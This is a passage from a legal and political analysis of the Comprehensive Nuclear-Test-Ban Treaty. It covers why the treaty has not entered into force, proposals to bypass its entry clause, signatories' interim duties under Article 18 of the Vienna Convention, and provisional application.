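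Russia could easily withdraw its ratification because the treaty was not in force. Article IX requires six months' notice and a statement of reasons only from parties, and the treaty has no parties yet. A treaty can therefore lose ratifications during a long wait to enter into force.

### The conference of September 2025

The ratifying states held their fourteenth conference under Article XIV in New York on 26 September 2025. El Salvador's delegate said that speakers were addressing a practically empty room and asked what message that sent to the world. Only Papua New Guinea, which is not an Annex 2 state, had ratified the treaty since the previous conference in 2023. In their declaration, the states regretted that no Annex 2 state had joined for many years and that one had withdrawn its ratification, a reference to Russia, which they did not name. They encouraged members to appoint coordinators,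 hold regional seminars and keep a list of countries willing to help with outreach.

The conference's measures were modest because Article XIV allows it to do little more than encourage others to ratify. China, Egypt and Israel did attend and speak. *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) reports what Egypt and Israel said about their own positions and how Iran replied to Israel. The table lists these statements alongside the positions of the other states whose ratifications are missing.

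| State | Signed | Stated reason or position |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Says it supports the treaty, but has set no date for ratifying |
| Egypt | Yes | Wants all states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear powers to disarm as it requires |
| India | No | Objects that the treaty sets no timetable for disarmament and that its entry clause is coercive |
| Iran | Yes | Calls Israel's nuclear weapons the greatest threat in the region |
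| Israel | Yes | Wants complete monitoring in the Middle East, and will decide in light of the regional situation |
| North Korea | No | Refuses talks on limiting its nuclear arsenal |
| Pakistan | No | Ties its position to India's, and offered India a two-way test ban in 2016 |
| Russia | Yes | Withdrew its ratification to match the United States |
| United States | Yes | The Senate doubted that the arsenal would stay reliable and that other states' compliance could be checked |

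The entries for China, Iran and North Korea describe their general positions rather than their reasons for not ratifying. Several other states give reasons that depend on a rival: Russia points to the United States, Pakistan to India, and Israel to its neighbours. Egypt's demand that every state join the Non-Proliferation Treaty is aimed at least partly at Israel, the only Middle Eastern state that has never joined. Egypt also told the conference that it was illogical to treat all the missing states alike. It has a point, since it has no nuclear weapons and has already promised not to build any.

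### Threats to test again

On 30 October 2025, about a month after the conference, President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing for the first time since 1992. He said testing had to be on equal terms with Russia and China and accused both of testing in secret, which they deny.

The United States made a more specific accusation on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the United States had never before directly accused China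 of violating its obligations as a signatory.

China's foreign ministry called the charges "outright lies", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026). The public evidence is inconclusive. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, examined satellite images and found nothing to support or disprove the accusation, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026). *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published by the Polish research institute PISM eleven days after the speech, noted that no other government had confirmed the claim, though it was consistent with independent experts' earlier suspicions.

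An on-site inspection might help settle such a dispute, but the treaty's provisions for one don't apply until it is in force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe some of one another's experiments.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and has campaigned for the treaty for decades, wrote in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that by September 2026 the United States had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing. He believed the White House was still exploring its options. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the IAEA, said Russia would take proportionate countermeasures if the United States or any other country tested. Ulyanov thought it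 too optimistic to rule out such a test.

The treaty gained one member in the year before its thirtieth anniversary in September 2026. Tonga signed and ratified it on 7 July, becoming the 179th state to ratify and completing the treaty's membership in the Pacific (CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026)). Tonga is not on Annex 2, so its ratification did not reduce the number still needed for entry into force. Russia's foreign ministry welcomed the news and blamed the United States for keeping the treaty out of force, although Russia had already withdrawn its own ratification.

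Nuclear testing has nearly stopped. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's preparatory organisation, told the UN General Assembly in August 2026 that there had been more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than twelve in the past three decades (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). North Korea is the only country known to have tested this century.

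### Would another clause have worked?

The table shows when governments would have met each alternative condition for entry into force if they had ratified on the same dates.

| Condition instead of all 44 | When met |
|---|---|
| Any three of the five recognised nuclear powers | June 2000 |
| Any 30 of the 44 | July 2000 |
| Any 40 of the 44 | Never |
| 95% of the 44 | Never |
| All five recognised nuclear powers | Never |
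| Those five, plus India, Israel and Pakistan | Never |

At its peak, between 2012 and 2023, the treaty had 36 of the 44 required ratifications, so it would not have entered into force even under a rule that allowed four to be missing. The American waiver would have failed too, because the conference could meet only after all five nuclear powers had ratified, and the United States and China have not.

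The treaty would have entered into force only under much looser conditions. A clause requiring ratification by any three nuclear powers would have been met in June 2000, when Russia joined France and the United Kingdom, and with the same 180-day wait the treaty would have entered into force that December. But Russia ratified knowing that the treaty would not bind it until the United States and China had also ratified, and under a looser clause it might well have waited for them. The nuclear powers might also never have accepted a looser clause, since Russia, China and the United Kingdom had all argued for the strict one in 1996.

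A shorter list of states required to ratify would probably not have brought in the United States. The senators who voted against the treaty in 1999 worried mainly about the American arsenal and about verification, and they would have had the same concerns whether the list had five states or 44. The treaty's supporters needed at least 18 more votes. A shorter list that included the United States would also have given the Senate no deadline.

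If the test ban treaty had required ratification by any 65 states, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, the Senate would have faced a deadline. It might then have voted later, after more preparation, or voted a second time. But the deadline was only one of several reasons for the Senate's 1997 vote on the convention, and a deadline alone probably wouldn't have won over 18 senators.

China is harder to judge. Koplow reports that some observers expect China, and perhaps Israel, to ratify soon after the United States does. If they are right, China's failure to ratify depends much more on the US decision than on how many countries are on the list of required ratifiers. A list of only the five nuclear powers might have made China less willing to ratify, because the treaty could then have bound China while India remained free to test. India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

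Under the present entry-into-force clause, the treaty would not take effect even if the United States, China and Israel all ratified it. India and Pakistan would each need a reason to join, and Koplow, writing in 2017, finds it even harder to imagine North Korea and Iran joining. Russia has since withdrawn its ratification, which the treaty also needs.

The entry-into-force clause keeps the treaty from binding the states that want it, including France and the United Kingdom. These states go without a permanent ban and the right to demand inspections of one another. For most of them this is a modest loss, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbids them to test. The clause also made it easier for Russia to withdraw its ratification. But the United States, China, India and the others have stayed out mostly by choice, and if the treaty had entered into force without China, inspectors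 still could not have used it to investigate the alleged test there in 2020.

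## Can an entry-into-force clause be changed or bypassed before the treaty is in force?

Governments that come to regret an entry-into-force clause can't simply amend it. The CTBT's amendment procedure, for example, works only after the treaty enters into force, which the clause prevents. Koplow calls this a Catch-22 and notes that amendment provisions are not among the final clauses that apply from a treaty's adoption.

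States can still change a treaty by writing a second one, but only for the states that accept it. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when two treaties cover the same subject, the later one generally governs relations between states that have joined both. Between a state that has joined both and a state that has joined only one, the treaty they share applies.

Governments have tried a few times to revise a treaty before it entered into force. A 1973 convention on pollution from ships needed ratification by 15 states with half the world's shipping tonnage. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it, and together they had less than 1%. After a series of tanker accidents, states negotiated a 1978 protocol that absorbed the convention and postponed its rules on chemicals, and the combined treaty entered into force in 1983. A similar attempt failed for START II. A 1997 protocol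 would have given both sides more time to destroy their weapons, but it needed fresh approval from the US Senate, which never gave it.

### The seabed agreement of 1994

The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea covers most human activity on the oceans. Governments quickly accepted nearly all of it except Part XI, which set up an international regime for mining the deep seabed and sharing the proceeds. The Reagan administration objected to how Part XI allocated mining sites, technology and money. It refused to sign the convention and urged US allies to stay out too.

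The convention needed 60 ratifications from any states, so the United States could not block it. The sixtieth ratification set entry into force for 16 November 1994. Governments had been consulting informally about Part XI since 1990, and now they had a deadline. They could not amend the convention before that date, and amending it afterwards would have been slow, so on 28 July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an Implementing Agreement instead. It removed limits on production, softened the duty to share mining technology, cut fees and gave the United States more weight in decisions. According to Koplow, diplomats avoided the word "amendment" because it could have suggested that they had renegotiated the whole convention and that legislatures had to approve it again.

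The 1994 Agreement changed the mining rules but kept the convention's entry-into-force clause, because states had already met its requirements. The Agreement is a precedent for rewriting a treaty before it enters into force, but not for removing a condition that states have failed to meet.

Under Article 2 of the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994), states must read the Agreement and Part XI as a single instrument, and the Agreement prevails wherever they conflict. Under Article 4, a state that joins the convention after July 1994 automatically accepts the Agreement, and no state can join the Agreement without also joining the convention.

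Many of the states that had already ratified the convention did not want to go back to their parliaments. Any state that had ratified could instead sign the Agreement under a simplified procedure and would be bound a year after the Agreement's adoption unless it objected in writing. Sixteen states became bound this way.

### Taking part before ratifying

The Agreement needed 40 states to consent before it could enter into force, including at least seven from a group that had invested early in seabed mining, five of them developed countries. Only six states had consented by 16 November 1994, according to the dates on the United Nations depositary's status page, *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. Without some interim arrangement, the convention would have entered into force that day with the old mining rules.

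The negotiators had provided for this by making the Agreement apply provisionally from 16 November to every state that had signed it or supported its adoption in the General Assembly, unless the state opted out. Afghanistan and Bhutan never signed, but the depositary lists both as applying it from that day. Brazil, Denmark and Sweden signed but opted out.

A state that applied the Agreement provisionally could take part in the International Seabed Authority, which administers the mining rules, and could sponsor a company's application to explore. It had to apply the Agreement only in accordance with its own laws. If it later stopped applying the Agreement without becoming a party or a provisional member of the Authority, any exploration plan that depended on its sponsorship would end.

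Provisional application would also have ended, without the Agreement entering into force, if too few of the early investors had consented by 16 November 1998. The Netherlands' consent on 28 June 1996 met the conditions, and the Agreement entered into force thirty days later. Koplow writes that the United States applied it provisionally for four years, but according to the depositary, provisional application ended for everyone on 28 July 1996. After that, a state that had not ratified could remain only a provisional member of the authority, until November 1998 at the latest.

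The Agreement had 153 parties by November 2025, including Germany, Japan, France and the United Kingdom. The United States is not a party, although its objections did most to shape the Agreement. The US Senate never approved the package.

### Koplow's agreement for the test ban

Koplow proposes a similar Implementing Agreement for the CTBT. It would incorporate the whole treaty except the paragraph that requires all 44 ratifications. Each state that joined would choose when the ban took effect for it: as soon as the agreement allowed, a year later, or only once all 44 had ratified, as the treaty now requires. A state could later change its choice. This would give the CTBT a waiver like the one in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, although the CTBT's negotiators had rejected a waiver.

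A state would have to ratify the CTBT before or when it joined the agreement. It could accept the agreement by signature alone, by a signature that took effect after a year, or by ratification. The agreement would enter into force one year after any twenty states had accepted it. The test ban would take effect one year after any twenty had chosen to be bound without waiting for all 44 ratifications that the CTBT requires. Strictly speaking, these states would be bound by a copy of the CTBT, and the original would still need the 44 ratifications to enter into force.

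The waiver would let governments negotiate over the rivals that matter to them. For example, the United States could wait for Russia and China without also waiting for North Korea. A cautious state on the list could ratify and keep the original condition. It would take on no new obligations, but it would bring the number of ratifications closer to the required 44.

Koplow acknowledges several differences from the 1994 case.

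| | Seabed agreement | Koplow's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To bring in the United States and other industrial states | To let willing states proceed without some that the treaty treats as essential |
| What changes | Many of the rules on mining | Only the condition for entry into force |
| Ratifications needed | 40, including seven early investors | Any 20 |
| Signature with a one-year delay | Only for states that had already ratified the convention | For any state |
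| Joining the original treaty alone | No longer allowed | Still allowed |

He leaves the last option open partly because he doubts that a later treaty can lawfully close an earlier one to new members. The difference in aim matters most. In 1994 the existing members gave up some of what they had won to gain richer partners, and they had a fixed deadline. The CTBT's supporters have no deadline, and a bypass would not in itself bring them new members. Gabriella Venturini, a legal scholar whom Koplow cites, considered the same idea in 2014 and thought the CTBT's members were highly unlikely to attempt anything so complex.

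### Carlson's options

Carlson compared a wider range of options in a 2019 paper that Japan's mission in Vienna helped fund. Four of the options would bring the whole treaty into effect, and another four would strengthen only the ban on testing.

| Option | Legal basis | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| New treaty | States' general freedom to make treaties | The states that join it |
| Changing Article XIV by a later agreement | The 1994 seabed precedent | The states that join it |
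| Waiving Annex 2 | The ratifying states' power to give up a right of their own | Every ratifying state |
| Applying the whole treaty provisionally | Article 25 of the Vienna Convention | The states that negotiated the treaty |
| Security Council resolution against testing | Chapter VII of the UN Charter | The Council, including its five permanent members |
| Applying only Article I, the ban itself, provisionally | Article 25 of the Vienna Convention | The negotiating states, and then each state that takes part |
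| Unilateral declaration | A public promise made with the intention of being bound | Only the state that makes it |
| Collective statement against testing | Not binding in itself, though it may help a general rule to form | The states that endorse it |

A new treaty could copy the CTBT with a different entry-into-force clause, or be a short agreement like Koplow's. In either case, some states might have to ratify again. Formal amendment is impossible for now, so the second option would also require a further agreement.

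The waiver is Carlson's boldest idea. The ratifying states would declare, in a protocol or a resolution, that they no longer require all 44 ratifications. They would then set up the treaty's organisation and act as though the treaty were in force, and Carlson thinks the law would "follow the facts". He thinks an Article XIV conference could arguably decide this by consensus, because it may adopt measures to accelerate ratification. Koplow thinks these conferences have no power to change the condition. Koplow's reading is closer to the text, since dispensing with a ratification does not accelerate it. But if every ratifying state agreed, they could meet separately and would not need Article XIV.

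Provisional application of the whole CTBT would add the ban, the decision-making bodies and on-site inspections to the monitoring that already operates. Carlson counts every state that took part in the General Assembly's adoption of the treaty in 1996 as a negotiating state, and suggests that another Assembly resolution could express their agreement to provisional application. That is debatable, because India took part and voted no, and a majority vote would not show that India agrees.

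Carlson considers all four unrealistic for the same political reason. Whatever the law requires, he thinks every ratifying state, including those that missed the meeting, would have to support the step, or the CTBT would split into two regimes with different members. He sees little prospect of unanimous support, and thinks it would be as hard to get as the missing ratifications. He also finds it hard to imagine the others going ahead without the United States, because it is important to the treaty's aims and to funding the monitoring network.

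The narrower options need less agreement, but most of them also achieve less. A Security Council resolution is an exception because it could forbid testing by every state, including those that never signed. The Council has so far only called on states not to test, as it did in 1998 and 2016. Carlson doubted that the first Trump administration would support a binding ban, and Trump's 2025 announcement that the United States would resume testing makes such a ban look even less likely. Carlson also doubts that the Council could order states to ratify.

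Applying Article I provisionally would bind only the states that volunteer and would require no new institutions or funding. Carlson thought governments could launch this within three to six months, but warned that low participation would make support for the treaty look weak. A unilateral declaration is even simpler. A state can't revoke one at will, whereas the testing moratoriums that most nuclear-armed states announced are only policies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbids many states to test, so for them either step would mostly repeat an existing promise. Either step would mean more from France or the United Kingdom, and much more from a state that has not ratified the CTBT.

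A collective statement would not be legally binding. In 2014, 104 states that had signed or ratified the CTBT, including the five recognised nuclear powers, endorsed a statement that described the testing moratorium as an international norm. A second statement could help the test ban become customary law, which forms when states consistently follow a practice and accept it as legally binding, but Carlson doubted that it would attract wider support than the first.

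### Division and pressure

Carlson's fear of a split applies to Koplow's plan. Some ratifying states would treat the test ban organisation as permanent, while others would still regard it as preparatory. Koplow admits that dividing the organisation's budget, which was $132 million in 2018, could become difficult, since only the first group would have to pay for inspections. But he considers the arrangement manageable, because both groups would have accepted the same ban and their duties would hardly conflict.

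The seabed case supports him on this. In September 2016, eighteen states, including Egypt and Iraq, belonged to the convention but not to the 1994 Agreement. In theory they could have demanded the old mining rules. They did not press the point, and the authority has worked under the new rules throughout. (This was easier because there was little to fight over. Russia's declaration to the depositary predicted no industrial mining for at least ten to fifteen years.)

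A ratifying state that stayed out of Koplow's agreement would lose only the assurance that the ban binds nobody until all 44 have ratified. Koplow replies that the state could still refuse to be bound itself until then, but has no right to impose that condition on others. This seems right, because the states that demanded the strict clause in 1996 mainly wanted to avoid being bound before their rivals, and his waiver would still protect them from that.

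He concedes more to the objection that a bypass would reduce pressure on the missing states. Campaigners can now tell each of them that it is blocking a treaty most of the world wants, and after a bypass they no longer could. He answers that this argument had failed for two decades, and that a bypass would reduce what a holdout could demand in return for ratifying. Nearly another decade has passed since he wrote, and no further state on the list has ratified.

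A treaty in force can also put pressure on holdouts to ratify, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the US Senate in 1997. If the test ban were in force, its members would gain seats on its executive council and the right to request inspections. But signatories already receive the monitoring data, so they would have less reason to ratify.

The more serious weakness is that few nuclear-armed states are likely to join. Only France and the United Kingdom, of the nine, still have CTBT ratifications in place, and Russia would have to ratify the treaty again before it could use the bypass. Koplow accepts that his agreement would be little more than symbolic unless the leading nuclear powers eventually joined. He wants it ready before the US Senate next votes on the CTBT, so that senators can approve both at once. But other governments rewrote the seabed rules for the United States, which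 still stayed out, and he expects them to hesitate to do that much work again without some assurance that the United States will ratify.

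## What must a signatory refrain from before it ratifies?

Governments have not adopted any of the proposals to bypass the CTBT's entry-into-force clause. For now, the treaty legally restrains nuclear testing only through Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the interim duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. A state's position under the CTBT depends on what it has done so far.

| Position | States | When the duty ends |
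|---|---|---|
| Signed, with no ratification in place | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia, the United States and three others | When the state makes clear that it does not intend to join |
| Ratified | All other states that have signed, including France and the United Kingdom | If entry into force is unduly delayed |
| Neither | India, North Korea, Pakistan and others | They have no such duty |

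(If the treaty enters into force for a state, the full obligations replace the interim one.)

A signatory can therefore end the duty at any time. Rydberg (2024) writes in *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* that a state that has ratified cannot end it merely by announcing a change of mind. Russia may have avoided this restriction in 2023 by withdrawing its ratification while remaining a signatory. If the withdrawal was valid, Russia can now end the duty by sending a letter.

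A signatory's duty can also continue after a treaty enters into force for other states. Israel, for example, doesn't have to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, but as a signatory it must still refrain from defeating the treaty's object and purpose.

### What counts as defeating a treaty?

The Vienna Convention gives no criteria for "defeat" and uses the word nowhere else. Most examples that lawyers gave while drafting the rule concern treaties in which one state hands something over. Hersch Lauterpacht, who reported on treaty law to the International Law Commission in 1953, imagined a state that promises territory to another and then, before ratifying, disposes of the public property that should have gone with it. Researchers at Harvard had suggested in 1935 that a state would also breach the duty if it agreed not to fortify a place on its frontier and then built forts there while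 ratification was pending.

A ban on conduct fits this pattern less easily, because a state that explodes a bomb today can still stop tomorrow. Klabbers (2001) argues in *How to Defeat a Treaty's Object and Purpose Pending Entry into Force* that the traditional rule works well for contractual treaties, which resemble a bargain, but not for normative ones, which lay down general rules. Scholars have proposed several tests to make the rule more precise. The table applies five of them to a CTBT signatory that openly explodes one nuclear device.

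| Test | Question | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Later performance | Is it now impossible or pointless to carry out the treaty? | Probably not |
| Essential element | Has the state damaged something central to the treaty? | Yes |
| Bad faith | Did the state mean to undermine the treaty? | Depends on its motive |
| Manifest intent | Does its conduct show such an intention, whatever it says? | Probably, if it plans more tests |
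| Facilitation | Has it disturbed the situation in which other states are deciding whether to ratify? | Probably |

The later-performance test is the most lenient. Jonas writes in *The object and purpose of a treaty* that one could reasonably believe the United States may conduct one nuclear test, or even ten, without defeating the CTBT. This view overlooks what a state learns from testing. The Arms Control Association (2025) values the norm against testing partly because it makes new warhead designs harder to develop. A signatory that perfected a warhead and then ratified would keep the design, so a long enough series of explosions could remove much of the treaty's value even if the state never tested again. The later-performance test doesn't specify how many explosions that would take.

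Under the essential-element test, a single nuclear explosion would defeat the CTBT's object and purpose, because Article I bans every such explosion. Carlson takes roughly this view, arguing that Article 18 already applies the basic ban to signatories and that helping another state to test could also breach Article 18. Similarly, a legal scholar whom Rydberg quotes thought that signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to observe most of its basic prohibitions before it entered into force.

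The problem with this approach is that signing a treaty would have nearly the same effect as ratifying it, at least for the provisions governments care about most. Rydberg takes the more cautious view that breaking a core provision may be serious enough to defeat a treaty but does not do so automatically.

Under the bad-faith test, a government that sets off a nuclear explosion because its engineers doubt an old warhead might pass, while one that rushes to finish a new warhead before ratifying would fail. But both governments would probably claim to be checking an old warhead. Klabbers prefers a test of manifest intent, which he considers relatively objective. A signatory that announced a new programme of nuclear explosions would very likely fail that test, but a single explosion in response to a rival's is harder to judge.

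Jonas proposes the facilitation test. He thinks Article 18 exists to preserve the situation at the time of signature, so that each country's legislature can review the treaty without other signatories manoeuvring for advantage. All five recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing when the CTBT opened for signature. If one of them resumed testing, legislatures elsewhere would have to decide on the ban in very different circumstances.

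In a joint statement in 2016, the five powers recognised that any nuclear explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT. Carlson notes that they held over 95% of the world's nuclear weapons. Their statement is better evidence than any of the scholarly tests, because these governments were describing a limit on their own conduct. But Carlson warns that it reflected the Obama administration's policy, and that Republicans strongly opposed giving the treaty more legal effect without the Senate.

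The second Trump administration may have weakened that objection by accusing China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020. The Arms Control Association understood this as a charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. If so, the charge holds only if a test by a signatory defeats the treaty's object and purpose, which would also restrict the United States, since it is a signatory too.

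A deliberate nuclear explosion by a signatory would most likely breach Article 18, but it is unclear whether anyone could enforce the rule. Rydberg found no case in which a court or tribunal had held that a state violated Article 18.

### Does the rule bind the United States?

The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. France, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea are not parties either. Article 18 can apply to such states only if it also expresses customary law. Rydberg holds that it does, and therefore binds every state except persistent objectors.

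Carlson is less sure about the United States. The State Department accepts that "many" provisions of the Vienna Convention are customary international law, but its statement doesn't list them. At a Senate hearing in 2016, a former senior official said Article 18 was one reason the Senate had never approved the convention. If a president's signature can create legal obligations, senators lose some of their power to approve or reject them.

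American practice supports Rydberg's view. Successive administrations have referred to the country's obligations as a signatory, and two wrote formal letters to end such obligations, which they would have had little need to do if signature had created none. The senators' complaint is about how the United States divides power at home, so it is not the consistent objection abroad that could exempt the country from a customary rule.

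### How states end the duty

Article 18 doesn't specify how a signatory must make clear its intention not to become a party. At the Vienna conference in 1968, the French delegation suggested that the most obvious way to do this was to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Critics pointed out that this would make the rule useless, since every breach would also end the duty.

The clearest way for a signatory to show that it will not ratify is to write to the depositary. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, then a US under secretary of state, wrote to the UN Secretary-General about the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. He wrote that the United States did not intend to become a party and therefore had "no legal obligations arising from its signature". Sudan sent a nearly identical notice in 2008. In July 2019 the Trump administration used the same wording for the Arms Trade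 Treaty, which the United States had signed in 2013.

Jonas thinks the vagueness of the duty helped persuade the United States to declare by letter that it would not join the Rome Statute. Its signature might have obliged it to hand over suspects, or weakened its objections to trials of Americans, and the Bush administration did not want to take that risk. People often call sending such a letter "unsigning", but the depositary still lists the American and Sudanese signatures, with a note beside each.

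Rydberg goes further and says the United States had breached Article 18 before Bolton's letter, by seeking agreements under which other countries promised not to surrender Americans to the court. This is doubtful because the United States signed the first such agreement, with Romania, in August 2002, about three months after the letter.

Governments have also used less formal methods. The Bush administration repeatedly opposed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent a notice, and one of its officials insisted in 2002 that its position was already clear. Russia's foreign ministry was more precise about START II, declaring on 14 June 2002 that Russia no longer considered itself bound to refrain from acts that would deprive the treaty of its object. Rydberg accepts public declarations if they are reasonably formal, but recommends notifying the depositary or every other signatory. Direct notice is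 sensible because other governments may be holding back in the belief that the duty still applies.

A state that has agreed to apply part of a treaty provisionally under Article 25 must perform that part, which is a stronger duty than the interim obligation under Article 18. Rydberg argues that Article 18 continues to protect the rest of the treaty, so a state can have both duties at once. Ending provisional application doesn't necessarily end the interim obligation. Under Swiss law, for example, provisional application lapses if the government fails to send the treaty to parliament within six months, although Switzerland may still intend to ratify.

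The two duties can also end together. In 2009 Russia notified the depositary of the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers trade and investment in energy, that it did not intend to join. Provisional application ended that October, but Russia did not formally ask to be removed as a signatory until April 2018. Rydberg finds Russia's position between those dates unclear. The 2009 notice arguably ended both duties, because it stated the intention that Article 18 requires.

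### Has anything released states from the CTBT?

The US Senate's 1999 vote against the CTBT did not by itself make clear that the United States would never join, because the Senate can legally consider the treaty again (Nagan and Slemmens 2010). After the vote, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to several signatories, including China and Russia, that the United States would continue to act "in accordance with its obligations as a signatory".

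Albright's sentence was an assurance to other governments that the duty still applied, and the United States remained in the treaty's preparatory commission. Both facts count against Rydberg's reading of this episode as a declaration that the United States would not join. Rydberg doubts only whether the declaration was clear enough.

The first Trump administration's 2018 announcement that it would not seek ratification is a closer case. But it did not rule out ratification by a later president, and the same policy document promised continued support for the commission and its monitoring system. Carlson mentions an argument that a state whose ratification the treaty requires may breach Article 18 simply by opposing ratification. This can't be right as a general rule, because Article 18 allows any signatory to decide against joining.

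The United States therefore probably remains bound, but a president could end the duty with a letter like Bolton's. Carlson suggests that taking part in the preparatory commission limits a state's freedom to renounce the CTBT. Taking part may well create duties concerning the commission itself, such as paying contributions. But it would be odd if it also kept a signatory from renouncing the treaty, since even a full party could withdraw on six months' notice.

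Delay matters only for the states that have ratified. The Vienna Convention doesn't define "unduly delayed". Carlson, writing after 22 years, argued that time alone does not make a delay undue, and that the test is whether the delay is frustrating the treaty's purpose or has made the treaty less relevant. He thought it had done neither, because nearly every nuclear-armed state had stopped testing, most of the monitoring system was working, and governments still met to promote entry into force.

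Rydberg also sees a compelling argument that the delay is not undue, yet she doubts that the treaty will ever get the ratifications it needs. Those views are hard to reconcile, because a delay with no likely end looks increasingly like a failure. Carlson's reasons have weakened too, because Russia withdrew its ratification and the United States threatened to resume testing. A ratifying state could now make a respectable case for release. But even Russia justified its withdrawal by citing the United States, not the delay, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would forbid most of the other ratifying states from testing anyway.

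### Restraint beyond the legal duty

States sometimes observe an unratified treaty much more fully than Article 18 requires. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, and later to 2,250. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never approved the treaty.

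President Reagan had campaigned against SALT II and did not intend to ratify it, which on most readings ended the American duty under Article 18. He still promised in 1982 not to undercut existing arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Both countries broadly kept to the treaty's numerical limits, though the Soviet Union never removed the roughly 250 launchers and bombers needed to get down to 2,250. The United States also accused the Soviet Union of breaking other provisions, including by testing a second new type of land-based missile.

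Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer be guided by these limits, and that November the country exceeded one of them by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. If the treaty had been in force, it would already have expired at the end of 1985.

A few extra launchers would hardly have defeated the object and purpose of SALT II. The two governments probably respected the limits because each expected that if it exceeded them, the other would too, and because satellites let each count most of the other's launchers. This kind of restraint can achieve more than the interim obligation, but a government can drop it as soon as it sees an advantage in doing so.

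The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in July 1974, went unratified for longer. It prohibited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Both governments said they would observe the limit, although the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. For years American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but outside seismologists disputed their estimates of the explosions' size. The two countries measured each other's tests on site in 1988 and agreed on stronger verification in 1990, and the Senate then approved the treaty 98 to 0.

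The delayed start also gave both governments time to finish work on larger weapons. The United States tested several devices with yields far above 150 kilotons in the first months of 1976. The treaty allowed such tests until 31 March, so it is hard to argue that they defeated its object and purpose.

### Before signature

A state has no duty under Article 18 until it signs, and it may do its most damaging testing before then. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom had stopped testing by the time CTBT negotiations began in 1994, but France and China had not finished. In June 1995 President Chirac announced that France would carry out a final series of tests and then sign the ban. France conducted six in the South Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996. China conducted two tests in 1995 and two more in 1996, the last on 29 July, eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature.

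Both then signed on the first day, along with the other three recognised nuclear powers, as Kurosawa records in *Basic Obligations of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Their tests did not violate the interim obligation, because they had not yet signed the treaty, and the approaching ban had given them a reason to test quickly. The tests may also have made it easier for both governments to accept the ban, since France in particular wanted data for maintaining its weapons by computer simulation.

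The International Law Commission's 1966 draft extended the duty to states that had agreed to negotiate a treaty, for as long as the talks continued, but the Vienna conference removed that provision. It would have given critics of the French and Chinese tests a better legal argument, though both governments could have replied that nobody had yet settled what the treaty would ban.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the incentive for a last-minute rush by using a past date as the baseline, as the Kyoto Protocol did when it measured emissions against 1990 levels. This does not work for a test ban, because a state keeps what it learned from an explosion whatever date the treaty uses.

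## How does provisional application bind a state?

A state that breaks a treaty it has agreed to apply provisionally can owe damages, even if it never ratifies the treaty. Russia, for example, signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 but never ratified it, and in 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion for breaking it.

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can agree to provisional application in the treaty itself or in some other way, and a state can normally stop by giving notice that it will not join. Provisional application is fairly rare. Mik (2022), in *Provisional Application of Treaties*, cites an estimate that states provisionally apply about 3% of the treaties registered with the United Nations each year. Most of these are between two parties.

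### Why the wording changed

The International Law Commission's 1966 draft called provisional application "entry into force provisionally", because most treaties of the time used similar wording. Paul Reuter, a member of the Commission, had objected in 1965 that entry into force and the application of a treaty's rules were entirely different. States that start early usually want the main rules to apply at once, without the rest of the treaty, such as its final clauses. Humphrey Waldock, who drafted the articles, thought the difference was only doctrinal.

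The governments sided with Reuter. At the Vienna conference in 1968, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia proposed the word "application" in place of "entry into force", according to the UN Secretariat's *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention* (2013). The Czechoslovak delegation argued that a treaty could hardly have two entries into force, and France found provisional entry into force hard to define legally. The change passed by 72 votes to 3.

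The change in wording to "apply" raised doubt about whether provisionally applied treaties are binding, as treaties in force are by definition. India argued in 1969 that states applying a treaty provisionally would have only the general duty of good faith that became Article 18. The United Kingdom and Norway disagreed. Yugoslavia proposed an article declaring that provisionally applied treaties are binding, but the drafting committee left it out because it considered the point self-evident, though including it would have prevented some later legal uncertainty. India's reading would have made provisional application nearly useless, since signatories have the Article 18 duty anyway.

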